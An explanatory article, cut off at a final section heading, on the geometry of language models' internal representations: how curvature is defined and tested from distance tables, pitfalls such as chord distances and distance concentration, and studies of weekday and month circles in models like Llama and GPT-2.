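# The geometry of AI models' internal representations: how curvature and structure are tested

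## What does it mean for a model's representations to have a shape?

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which the network then updates step by step. Researchers call such a list a hidden state, an activation or a representation. The numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so the lists for many words form a cloud of points. The points for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may lie close together, and those for "Monday" and "granite" far apart. The geometry of representations is the study of the distances between these points, and its central question is whether those distances fit a flat space, a sphere, a branching space that resembles a tree, or no regular shape.

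Part of the difficulty is that researchers measure distance inside a model in several ways and use the word "curvature" for at least three different quantities.

### The vectors inside a model

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the vector that runs through the stack the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes its input from the stream by a linear formula and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's first vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model used in many geometry experiments, has 4,096. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026)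 describes how, after the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. Each hidden state belongs to a particular layer and a particular token, so a claim about the shape of "the representations" has to specify both.

Researchers often use two tools to study these shapes. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. The pictures in most papers plot the points along the top two or three of these directions. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, fitted to predict a known quantity, such as a year.

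The space that holds all these vectors is flat. Its straight-line distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates, in 4,096 dimensions just as in two. In his 1854 lecture *On the Hypotheses which lie at the Bases of Geometry*, the mathematician Riemann used the word "flat" only for spaces where the squared length of a small step is a sum of squares. So any curvature found in a model must belong to a subset of the surrounding space or come from a different rule for distance.

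### Four geometries of one model

The simplest candidate for the shape is the cloud of points with the straight-line distances, or chords, between them. (Many papers instead use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.) Chords fit a flat space exactly because they are measured in one. Tests on the distances are needed to determine how many dimensions that fit requires, and whether a curved surface with fewer dimensions would fit nearly as well.

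In a second geometry, the points for one concept lie along a smooth curve or surface, called a feature manifold. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley plotted hidden states for the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found a single curve that winds through several dimensions. The order of the points along the curve matched the order of the years almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The natural distance between two points on such a curve is the length of the curve between them.

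Arcs and chords can differ a good deal. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.90 apart by arc and 0.87 by chord, but Monday and Thursday are 2.69 apart by arc and only 1.95 by chord. A gap of three days is therefore three times a gap of one day by arc, but only about two and a quarter times by chord. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule for short distances as t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12, where t is the chord, r is the arc, and κ is larger for sharper bends (for a circle of radius R, it is 1/R²).

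Modell and colleagues give an argument for preferring distances measured along the curve. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the number of years between two dates. They prove that if cosine similarity falls off with that distance in the same way everywhere on the curve, at least between close neighbours, then lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept. This condition is a hypothesis about models, and researchers have to check it for each concept.

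The third option ignores the positions of the hidden states and counts two of them as far apart if the model, continuing its computation from each, gives very different output probabilities. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compare two sets of probabilities by their Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. A pullback metric carries such a distance back into the hidden states. If J is the table of rates at which each output changes with each coordinate of the hidden state, then the length of a small step s is the length of Js.

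With seven weekdays and one category for all other words, the output has seven degrees of freedom, so under this output distance at least 4,089 of Llama's 4,096 independent directions have length zero at any hidden state. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) add a small constant in every direction to make this a proper metric in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They also defend basing distance on outputs, arguing that activations matter only through the outputs they produce, so a distance that weights all 4,096 directions equally has little to do with what the model does.

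Finally, an experimenter can infer a shape from the model's answers alone. The experimenter asks how alike two colours are, for every pair in a list, or has the model pick an item that makes two differences equal. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) then places the items as points whose distances reproduce the answers as closely as possible. Psychologists developed this method for human subjects, whose internal states they could not read. The calculation uses no hidden states, so the map could be curved where the hidden-state vectors are flat, or the reverse, and any agreement between the two is an empirical finding.

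### Curvature measured from within

The physicist and physiologist Helmholtz explained what it means for a geometry to be curved in *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876). He imagined beings who live in a surface and perceive nothing outside it. They can find shortest lines by stretching threads along the surface, and they can build triangles from those lines. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a plane but to more on a sphere, where larger triangles have a larger surplus. For example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

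For a small triangle, the surplus in the angle sum, in radians, equals the area multiplied by a number K, which is the curvature at that place. K can also be found from circles, and both methods use only measurements made within the surface. A small circle of radius r, measured along the surface, has a circumference of about 2πr(1 − Kr²/6), which is shorter than a flat circle's where K is positive and longer where K is negative. The equator, taken as a circle around the pole, has a circumference four times its radius, compared with about 6.28 times for a flat circle.

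Helmholtz then imagined his beings on the surface of an egg. The angles of a triangle near the sharp end have a sum further from 180 degrees than those of a triangle with the same side lengths near the blunt end, so a triangle can't slide from one end to the other without changing shape. On a plane or a sphere, it can slide anywhere and keep its shape. Geometers call this property free mobility. It holds only where the curvature K is the same everywhere, because if a rigid figure fits in two places, the angles and circumferences there agree, and so K does too.

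In a space of more than two dimensions, each point has a separate curvature for every plane of directions through it. The space has constant curvature if all of these curvatures are equal, at every point. Diffgeom's *Constant-curvature metric*, a reference wiki entry, gives the modern statement of free mobility. For any two points, and any choice of perpendicular axes at each, some neighbourhood of the first point can be moved onto a neighbourhood of the second so that the axes line up and all distances stay the same.

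Only three kinds of space meet the condition, one for each sign of K.

- Flat space has K = 0. It is the only one of the three in which a figure can grow or shrink and keep its angles.
- Spherical space has K > 0. Shortest lines that start out side by side converge, and the whole space is finite in size.
- Hyperbolic space has K < 0. Such lines spread apart, and room grows exponentially with distance. At K = −1 a circle of radius 5 has a circumference of about 466, against 31 on a plane. A tree whose branches keep dividing needs room at that kind of rate, which is why people look for hyperbolic space wherever they suspect a hierarchy.

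These describe small regions. A space can have the same curvature as a plane and still close up on itself, as a cylinder does.

Saying that a space has constant curvature is a much stronger claim than saying it is curved. The curvature K of a surface generally has to be given at every point, whereas a space of constant curvature needs only one value. Riemann noted that the angles of a single triangle in such a space determine the angles of all the others. If a model's representation of colour had constant curvature, any pattern of differences among reds could be reproduced exactly among greens, and one bad mismatch would refute the claim. The sign of K doesn't depend on the unit of length, but its size means little by itself, because doubling every distance divides K by four and hidden states have no natural unit of length.

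### Bending without curvature

A sheet of paper rolled into a tube looks curved, but the lengths and angles of anything drawn on it stay the same. Measurements within a small patch of the paper therefore can't reveal that it has been rolled, which is why Riemann counted cylinders and planes as equivalent. The paper has extrinsic curvature, which is the way it bends through the surrounding space, but no intrinsic curvature, which can be detected by measuring triangles and circles drawn on the surface.

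An equation due to Gauss connects the two, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to hidden states. Take two perpendicular directions u and v in a surface. Let B(u,u) be the vector that describes how the surface bends away as one moves along u, B(v,v) the same for v, and B(u,v) the amount of twist between them. Because the surrounding space is flat,

K = B(u,u) · B(v,v) − |B(u,v)|².

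A tube of radius R has curvature 1/R around its circumference and zero along its length, so its Gaussian curvature K, the product of the two, is zero. A sphere of radius R curves the same way in both directions, by 1/R, so K is 1/R². A saddle curves up in one direction and down in the other, so K is negative.

The equation also shows why a curve has no intrinsic curvature, since intrinsic curvature requires two directions and a curve has only one. Someone confined to a circle could measure how far they had walked and notice that they had returned to the start, but they could not draw a triangle or a disc. A loop of months inside a model therefore lacks the intrinsic curvature of a sphere, although it has extrinsic curvature and its topology is that of a closed loop.

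Papers do not always distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic curvature. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text. The paper describes the count as lying on a manifold of intrinsic dimension 1. The "curvature" that many attention heads jointly produce there is the rippling of this one-dimensional curve through a larger subspace, so it is entirely extrinsic. Testing whether a model's geometry is intrinsically spherical or hyperbolic requires a concept that varies in at least two ways, such as hue together with lightness, or position on a globe.

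Standard comparison methods can also confuse a surface's own geometry with how it sits in the surrounding space. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare a flat sheet with the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Every distance along the sheet stays the same, but methods that compare positions in the surrounding space rate the two as very different. These methods can also rate two surfaces as similar because they look alike from outside, even though distances along them differ.

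### The turning angle of a text

A further quantity shares the name and concerns something else. As a model processes a passage, the hidden states of successive tokens trace a path. Let a be the step from one token's hidden state to the next, and b the step after it. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, define the local curvature of the path as the angle between the two steps:

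angle = arccos( a · b / (|a| |b|) ).

An angle of zero means that the path continues straight. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses a closely related measure called "trajectory curvature", which is one minus the cosine of that angle.

The turning angle along a path of token representations depends on the order of the tokens, so it is not a property of the surface the path lies on. A zigzag drawn on a flat table, for example, has large turning angles. Points drawn at random from a round, high-dimensional cloud would give about 120 degrees on average, because each step partly reverses the one before. Hosseini and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, the paths of natural passages straighten in the middle layers, and that they straighten less when the tokens are shuffled. They suggest that this reflects a flattening of the underlying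 manifolds. It may, but a path can also straighten on a surface whose intrinsic curvature has not changed, and we cannot tell the two cases apart from the angle alone.

### What rests on the choice

Common methods for studying models assume a particular geometry. Cosine similarity, for example, requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that fixes lengths and angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training does not determine which inner product to use. The model's output probabilities depend only on products between a vector for the context and a vector for each candidate word. If all the word vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the context vectors by the matching inverse, every probability stays the same, but the angles among the word vectors can change. The paper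 proposes a different inner product, built from the statistics of the vocabulary, that makes independently varying concepts, such as language (French or English) and gender (male or female), perpendicular, though a family of inner products meets this requirement.

The same kind of stretch turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, whose curvature is not constant, although the model behaves exactly as before. A loop remains a loop. Distances defined by outputs or by judgements also stay the same, because the outputs do. A report of constant curvature along a feature manifold therefore depends on the chosen inner product as well as the hidden states. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) consider the objection that training yields one definite set of weights, whose geometry is a fact. They accept this, but answer that the geometry can't be attributed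 to anything beyond that one training run unless it is shown to recur in others.

Probes are less affected, because their weighted sums can be adjusted to compensate for any such stretch. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about shape. A weighted sum can recover position along an arc almost as easily as along a straight line, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports quantities that are locally decodable from representations with substantial curvature.

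Steering, which means changing a hidden state during a run to alter the output, relies on a stronger assumption about shape. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the state along a straight line. That line is the shortest route only if the space between is flat in the sense relevant to the model's behavior. If the weekdays form a loop, the line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, away from the states the model normally produces. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the outputs along such lines became unnatural.

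## How can distances alone show that a space is curved?

Helmholtz's surface-dwellers could stretch threads and measure the angles between them. An experimenter who studies a model usually has only a table of the distances between pairs of items, with no information about the surface in between. This can be enough to find the curvature if the table covers at least four suitable points and holds the right kind of distance.

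Three points x, y and z, each π/2 (about 1.57) from the other two, can lie in flat space, on a sphere of radius 1 or in hyperbolic space of curvature −1, so these three distances alone don't show whether the space is curved. Adding a fourth point, the midpoint m of the shortest line from y to z, distinguishes the three spaces. The distance from x to m is 1.25 in the hyperbolic space, 1.36 in flat space and 1.57 on the sphere. On the sphere, x can be the North Pole and y and z points on the equator. Then m is also on the equator, so it is as far from the pole as y and z are.

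### Curvature from four distances

The line from a corner of a triangle to the middle of the opposite side is a median. In flat space its length follows from Pythagoras's theorem:

d(x,m)² = ½ d(x,y)² + ½ d(x,z)² − ¼ d(y,z)²

On a sphere of curvature K the rule is

cos(√K · d(x,m)) = [cos(√K · d(x,y)) + cos(√K · d(x,z))] / [2 cos(√K · d(y,z)/2)]

and in hyperbolic space the same rule holds with √−K in place of √K and the hyperbolic cosine, cosh, in place of the cosine. For K = −1 the right-hand side is 2.509/1.325 = 1.894, and 1.25 is the distance whose hyperbolic cosine is 1.894.

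In *Asymptotically Normal Estimation of Network Curvature*, Wilkins-Reeves and McCormick (2022) reverse this calculation by using the four distances to solve for K. If the three corners do not lie on one line, the median lengthens as K rises, so only one value of K fits. This holds in any number of dimensions, because in a space of constant curvature a triangle and its median always lie in a two-dimensional slice with the same curvature.

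The method is sensitive to error. Near K = 0, the median of the example triangle changes by about 0.14 for each unit of curvature, so a 5 per cent error in the median moves the estimate by half a unit. With sides a tenth as long, one unit of curvature would change the median by only 0.1 per cent, because small patches of any smooth surface are nearly flat. Negative curvature is harder to estimate precisely than positive curvature. Raising K from 0 to 1 lengthens the median by 0.21, but lowering it from −1 to −2 shortens the median by only 0.07. However negative K becomes, the median stays above 0.785, its length in a tree where three equal branches meet at m. Wilkins-Reeves and McCormick report an estimate of minus infinity when a measured median is too short for any hyperbolic space. They got the steadiest estimates from triangles close to equilateral.

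A real table of distances rarely includes an exact midpoint. The two statisticians choose the best approximate midpoint m for a pair of points y and z, mainly by looking for a triple in which d(y,m)² + d(z,m)² is close to half of d(y,z)². They then calculate upper and lower bounds on K that allow for the error. Good approximate midpoints are easy to find only in low dimensions. With n random points in p dimensions, the gap between a point and the nearest midpoint of two others shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/p). For 100 points, that factor is 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.63 in thirty.

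Other choices of fourth point can leave the curvature undetermined. Four points that are all π/2 apart form a regular tetrahedron in flat three-dimensional space, but they also fit on an ordinary sphere with a curvature of about 1.48. More generally, Kurt Gödel proved in the 1930s that any four points of flat space that do not share a plane also fit on some sphere, with the same distances measured along arcs instead of straight lines, as Liberti and Lavor (2015) recount in *Six mathematical gems from the history of Distance Geometry*. Saucan, in *Surface Triangulation*, shows that four points in general position can match two different curvatures, or none. For example, if three points are 2 apart from each other and a central point is 1 away from each of them, the four fit no surface of constant curvature, because those are the distances in a small tree. If three of the four points lie on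 one shortest line, as y, m and z do, at most one curvature fits.

### The chord trap

Suppose someone instead measures straight-line distances between the same four points of the sphere. The corners are now 1.41 apart, and m is 1.41 from x and 0.77 from y and z. Straight-line distances always fit flat space exactly, in this case three-dimensional space, so they reveal no curvature even though the points lie on a sphere.

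The point m is no longer a midpoint either, since 0.77 is more than half of 1.41. The midpoint of the chord from y to z lies inside the ball, 1.22 from x, as the flat formula predicts. In work on hidden states, the easiest way to make a midpoint is to average two vectors. The average lies on the chord, so the formula returns K = 0 whatever the shape of the feature manifold. Using the surface point m with chord distances also gives the wrong curvature, K = 1.23 for a sphere whose curvature is 1.

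A test of intrinsic curvature therefore needs distances along the surface. Researchers usually approximate them by linking each point to its near neighbours and adding up the lengths of the steps on the shortest path. Saucan proves that such networks can approximate any compact surface as closely as one likes, but the proof requires points packed densely over the whole surface. A few dozen words or colours may be far too few to meet that requirement.

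### Tests on the whole table

The midpoint method uses four distances at a time, while older tests use the whole table of distances to check whether any arrangement of points in a given space could have produced it.

A theorem that Isaac Schoenberg published in 1935 gives a test for flat space. If the points have coordinates in a flat space, their distances determine the inner products between them. The test computes these from a table of squared distances by subtracting each entry's row and column means, adding back the overall mean, and multiplying by −½. The eigenvalues of the resulting table measure how far the points spread along perpendicular directions. In flat space, each eigenvalue is a sum of squared coordinates, so none can be negative, and the number of positive ones is the dimension. If any eigenvalue is negative, no flat space of any dimension can hold the points.

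Lubold, Chandrasekhar and McCormick (2020), in *Identifying the Latent Space Geometry of Network Models through Analysis of Curvature*, set out the counterparts for curved spaces:

- For a sphere of curvature K, replace each distance d by cos(√K · d). The points fit if no eigenvalue is negative, and the number of positive ones is the dimension plus one.
- For hyperbolic space, replace each distance by cosh(√−K · d). The points fit if exactly one eigenvalue is positive, and the number of negative ones is the dimension.

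The arcs between the four points on the sphere give eigenvalues of 1.57, 1.23, 0 and −0.03 in the flat test, and the negative eigenvalue rules out flat space. The cosine test with K = 1 gives 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is the pattern of a two-dimensional sphere. For the hyperbolic version of the triangle, the cosh test with K = −1 gives 7.14, 0, −1.51 and −1.63, which is the pattern of a hyperbolic plane.

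Unlike the flat test, the curved tests need a value for K. A particular eigenvalue should be exactly zero, so Lubold and colleagues try a range of values for K and keep the one that brings this eigenvalue closest to zero. Such an eigenvalue exists only if the table has at least two more points than the space has dimensions. They also have to assume that a curved space is not arbitrarily close to flat, because no finite amount of data could distinguish such a space from a flat one.

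Noise affects all three tests in the same way, by shifting the eigenvalues, so a negative eigenvalue is evidence against flat space only if it is larger in magnitude than noise would produce. Weyl's inequality, a standard result about matrices, guarantees that no eigenvalue moves by more than the overall size of the error in the transformed table. Lubold and colleagues use it to show that their method finds the right geometry once the errors are small enough. In the example, the errors would have to be very small, because the only evidence against flat space is an eigenvalue of −0.03, and a 2 per cent error in one of the longer distances already changes an entry of the table by 0.05 before the means are subtracted.

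Determinants give a second way to run these tests. In 1841 Arthur Cayley found a determinant, built from the squared distances between points, that for four points equals 288 times the squared volume of their tetrahedron. Karl Menger later extended it to any number of dimensions, and it is now called the Cayley–Menger determinant. If the four points lie in a plane, the volume and the determinant are both zero. If the determinant is negative, no tetrahedron has those edge lengths.

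| Distances among x, y, z and m | x to m | Cayley–Menger determinant | Smallest eigenvalue in the flat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, K = −1 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −0.007 |
| Flat | 1.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Sphere, arcs | 1.57 | −1.88 | −0.03 |
| Sphere, chords | 1.41 | +1.37 | 0 |

The determinant is negative for both curved spaces, so here it can rule out flatness but can't show which way the space curves. To find the direction, one looks for a value of K that makes the determinant of the cosine or cosh table zero. Noisy data almost never give a determinant of exactly zero, so this test needs an error threshold, as the eigenvalue test does.

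### Fitting a map

With noisy data, a researcher often wants to know which space fits best, since none will fit exactly. Multidimensional scaling answers this by building a map. The classical version, as *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) lays it out, starts from Schoenberg's table:

1. Square the distances, remove the means and multiply by −½.
2. Find the eigenvalues, and for each one its eigenvector, a list with one number per item.
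3. Keep the largest positive eigenvalues, two of them for a flat map on paper.
4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are the items' coordinates.

If the distances come from a flat space with that many dimensions, the map reproduces them exactly. Otherwise the map is an approximation, and *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (2026) notes that users of the method judge its quality by the eigenvalues they discarded. This is risky when studying curvature, because curvature is one possible cause of negative eigenvalues, which step 3 discards.

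Stress measures the misfit between the original distances and those on the map. One common definition is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them. A flat map of the four points on the sphere has a stress of only about 0.04, counting each pair once, and would look accurate by eye. It keeps y and z exactly 1.57 apart and gets the distances from x right to within 0.005. Most of the error is in the distances from m to y and z. The map places m off the line between them, 0.81 from each instead of the true 0.785.

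Low stress in one space is therefore weak evidence until it is compared with the stress in other spaces, and those spaces should have similar freedom to fit the data. A map of n points in p dimensions uses n × p coordinates whether the space is flat, spherical or hyperbolic. The curved maps have one more adjustable number, K. A sphere with a very large radius is nearly flat, so the best sphere will fit almost any data at least about as well as the best plane. The same is true of hyperbolic space. An extra dimension adds a coordinate for every point, which gives a map far more freedom than K does. Comparing a two-dimensional sphere with three-dimensional flat space favours the flat space, because it can reproduce the sphere's chords exactly.

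One remedy is to fit each map to part of the distances and score it on the rest. Lubold and colleagues warn against doing this by deleting parts of a network, since that can change its structure unpredictably. The other is to find out how large a difference in stress would arise by chance.

Wang and Smith (2025), in *Geometric Model Selection for Latent Space Network Models*, show that a direct comparison can fail badly. They generated networks by scattering points in a flat or hyperbolic plane and linking nearby points more often. They then measured distance as the number of links on the shortest path, fitted a flat and a hyperbolic two-dimensional map to those distances, and chose the map with lower stress. For sparse networks of 100 points or more, this procedure labelled every network hyperbolic, including those generated in the flat plane.

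One correction shuffles the links at random, keeping their number, and checks whether the hyperbolic map has a larger advantage on the real network than on the shuffled ones. Another generates comparison networks from a flat model fitted to the data. At 200 points, shuffling correctly identified 99 per cent of the hyperbolic networks and 70 per cent of the flat ones, while the flat model identified 84 and 79 per cent. Both are big improvements, but they still mislabelled too many flat networks, about six and four in twenty respectively, when a test at the 5 per cent level should mislabel one. A likely reason is that shuffled networks have no geometry at all, and that the flat model draws each distance separately, so its comparison networks do not come from actual points in a plane.

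Wang and Smith's best-known example is a network of friendships in a karate club. The hyperbolic map had a lower stress (18.20) than the flat map (24.65), which earlier researchers had taken as evidence for hyperbolic space. Against the two sets of comparison networks, this advantage had p-values of 0.11 and 0.19. Wang and Smith conclude that flat geometry suits the club better. It would be safer to call the result inconclusive, because failing to reject flatness is weak evidence for it.

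### What order alone can show

Sometimes only the order of the distances is reliable, not their sizes. A subject may know that red is closer to orange than to blue without being able to put a meaningful number on either distance. Order provides much less information. In the triangle example, the three sides are longer than the median in both flat and hyperbolic space, and the median is longer than the distance from m to y. Because the ranking is the same in both spaces, it cannot be used to distinguish them with four points of this kind.

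Distances among more points can show that a space is curved. Tabaghi, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry of Similarity Comparisons*, sort all pairs of points from the farthest apart to the closest. They define the ordinal spread as the first position in this list by which every point has appeared at least once. It is largest when one central point is nearer to all the others than they are to one another.

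In a plane, at most seven points can form that pattern, such as the six corners of a regular hexagon and its centre. With seven outer points, at least two would be less than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and so closer to each other than the farther one is to the centre. The limit on a two-dimensional sphere is also seven. Hyperbolic space has no limit, because a polygon with any number of corners works if it is large enough. With 13 points, the highest spread that Tabaghi and colleagues found in half a million random draws from a plane was 56, while the hyperbolic plane reached the theoretical maximum of 67.

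The researchers draw many small subsets of the data and compare the distribution of spreads with that of random points in each kind of space. They tested this on data with a known geometry. For a random tree with 10,000 nodes, the distribution matched hyperbolic points best, even after they added noise to the distances and scrambled the order. For places on the globe, they computed great-circle distances and kept only their order. The 1,627 places in Illinois looked nearly flat, while 10,000 towns from around the world looked spherical, because only the worldwide sample covers enough of the Earth's surface for its curvature to show.

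These successes depend on two choices that an experimenter would have to justify when working with unknown data. The reference distributions assume that points follow a bell curve in flat and hyperbolic space and are evenly spread on the sphere. Because flat and spherical spaces have the same limit, the difference between Illinois and the world depends entirely on these assumptions. The limit in flat space also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large spread can indicate either hyperbolic space or a flat space with many dimensions. When the same team analysed gene activity in about 26,000 flatworm cells, they found that the closest match was a sphere with around 1,000 dimensions.

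### Agreement across places and planes

The formula calculates K from one triangle by assuming that the curvature is constant. If the curvature varies, the formula still gives a value, but it is the curvature of a constant-curvature surface that fits those four distances. To test whether the curvature is constant, one can repeat the estimate in different places and check whether the results agree within their errors.

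Curvature estimates must also agree across planes. For example, a space can give every point a position on a unit sphere and, separately, a height along a straight line. This space looks the same everywhere, but a triangle at a fixed height gives K = 1, while a triangle whose points lie along one great circle at different heights gives K = 0. Similarly, an experimenter who varied only a color's hue and lightness could find a constant curvature and miss a different one in the planes that involve saturation.

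Wilkins-Reeves and McCormick built a test of whether a single curvature fits the whole space. They pick several midpoints in different regions, calculate upper and lower bounds on the curvature K at each, and repeat this on resampled data. If the lower bound in one region keeps exceeding the upper bound in another, no single curvature can fit both. In simulations with two spheres of curvature 1 and 1.5 joined at a point, the test detected the mismatch more often as the data improved.

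They applied the test to five networks of physicists linked by joint papers. In astrophysics, the three best midpoints gave curvatures of −0.01, minus infinity and 0.31, and the test rejected constant curvature with a p-value of 0.03. With five networks tested, one result at that level is modest evidence. The p-values for the other four were 0.24, 1, 1 and 1, but they explain that the second and third midpoints in three of the networks were poor, which made the bounds very wide. A test with wide bounds rarely rejects anything. To support constant curvature, a study has to show that its estimates were precise enough to reveal a difference in curvature. The same applies to other local measures, such as the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of a network's links.

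### When all distances look alike

Distances between hidden states tend to bunch around a single value, a difficulty that does not arise with maps of the Earth. If two vectors have 4,096 independent random coordinates, the squared distance between them is a sum of 4,096 terms, and the chance variations in those terms mostly cancel. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the distance averages about 90.5 and typically varies by about 1. That spread is around 1 per cent of the average, compared with 42 per cent in three dimensions. Real hidden states usually vary along far fewer directions, so their distances bunch less tightly, but the effect does not disappear.

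Bunched distances undermine every method described so far. Points that are all equally far apart fit in flat space with enough dimensions, but they also fit on a sphere. They even get a perfect score on Gromov hyperbolicity, the usual test for tree-like distances, because a star with equal arms is a tree whose tips are all equally far apart. When distances are nearly equal, their order depends mostly on noise, and midpoints are almost impossible to find.

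The result has to be compared with what structureless data would give, using a comparison that suits the question. This matters in a recent dispute about whether different AI models come to share the same geometry. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with the width of the models even when their representations are unrelated. For scores that use all the inner products or distances, the chance level grows roughly as the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, whereas for scores that count shared nearest neighbours it does not depend on width. If each item has 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, about 1 per cent of those neighbours will match by chance. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić says the work began with the question of why two random, untrained models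 should get a similarity above zero.

Their correction keeps one model's vectors in place and shuffles the other model's vectors among the items. They recompute the score after each of many shuffles and count the real score as zero unless it beats nearly all the shuffled ones. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, they take the best shuffled match as well. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry vanished, while agreement about near neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the loss can come from how the correction treats the maximum over layers, and that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question.

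Shuffling of this kind cannot test for curvature, because relabelling the items in one table leaves all its distances unchanged, and therefore the eigenvalues, the medians and the stress as well. Shuffling the distances themselves does not work either, because the result may break the triangle inequality and no longer describe points in any space. A claim of curvature should instead be tested against random points in a flat space, with the same number of items, the same spread in each direction and the same measurement noise as the real data. These points have to go through every step of the analysis, including the construction of shortest paths, since Wang and Smith's flat networks looked hyperbolic after such a step. A negative eigenvalue or a short median is evidence of curvature only if it is more extreme than nearly all of those from the flat data.

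## Why do months and other ordered concepts form loops and curves inside models?

Researchers found the best-known shapes inside language models without any of these tests, by projecting hidden states onto two or three directions and looking at the plot. The days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles, and the years of a century lie on a long bent curve. Researchers have since studied what causes these shapes, whether the models' computations depend on them, and whether another shape would fit the data equally well.

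### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that a language model needs more than one direction to store. Many researchers had assumed that each concept needs only one. Under the paper's definition, two directions form a single two-dimensional feature if no rotation splits them into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A circle meets this definition because one coordinate of a point on it limits the other to at most two values. Latitude and longitude might not, since a model could store them as two independent quantities.

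Engels and colleagues searched hidden states with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Representing a circle takes many dictionary vectors that point in different directions within one plane. They therefore grouped dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the results. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found one group each for days of the week, months and twentieth-century years, all in calendar order around a circle. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, also had circles for days and months.

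To find out whether models rely on the circles, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month prompts correctly and 29 of the weekday prompts. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8 right, although it has the circles too, so having a circle does not guarantee the skill. On the two models that could do the task, they ran an intervention:

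1. Fit a linear probe that sends each day's hidden state to its own angle on a circle.
2. During a run on a prompt about Monday, replace Monday's point on the circle with another day's, such as Friday's.
3. Replace the rest of the hidden state with its average over all prompts, which removes any other trace of Monday.
4. Check whether the model now favours the answer that would be right for Friday.

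In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying in the whole hidden state from a Friday prompt. Engels and colleagues also tested points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the model's answers suggested that it encodes the day in the point's angle around the circle.

### What the circle does not do

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by ordinary addition, rather than by turning the circle of months halfway round. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When they copied the part of the hidden state that holds the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying in the other direction, from the August question into a plain addition prompt, made the model output 14 or, oddly, 114. Across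 all the month questions, this reverse copying produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and it never produced a month.

The model does the addition around layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues found no reliable circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25. They did find circles at layer 18, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 units, which suits decimal numbers rather than calendars. Their results are compatible with the earlier intervention, which changed the day or month the model started from and so did not show how the model does the addition.

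It is also unclear whether positions on the circle between two days represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the hidden state slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but found it small. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved the state towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between them.

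They also collected web excerpts that ended in a weekday. After they subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days, the hidden states fell into seven clusters with little between them. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle. A concept with only seven values may be a special case, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. For weekdays, though, the arc between Monday and Tuesday is mostly a line that researchers have drawn between two clusters, so its length depends partly on how the researchers drew it.

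### A curve that keeps count

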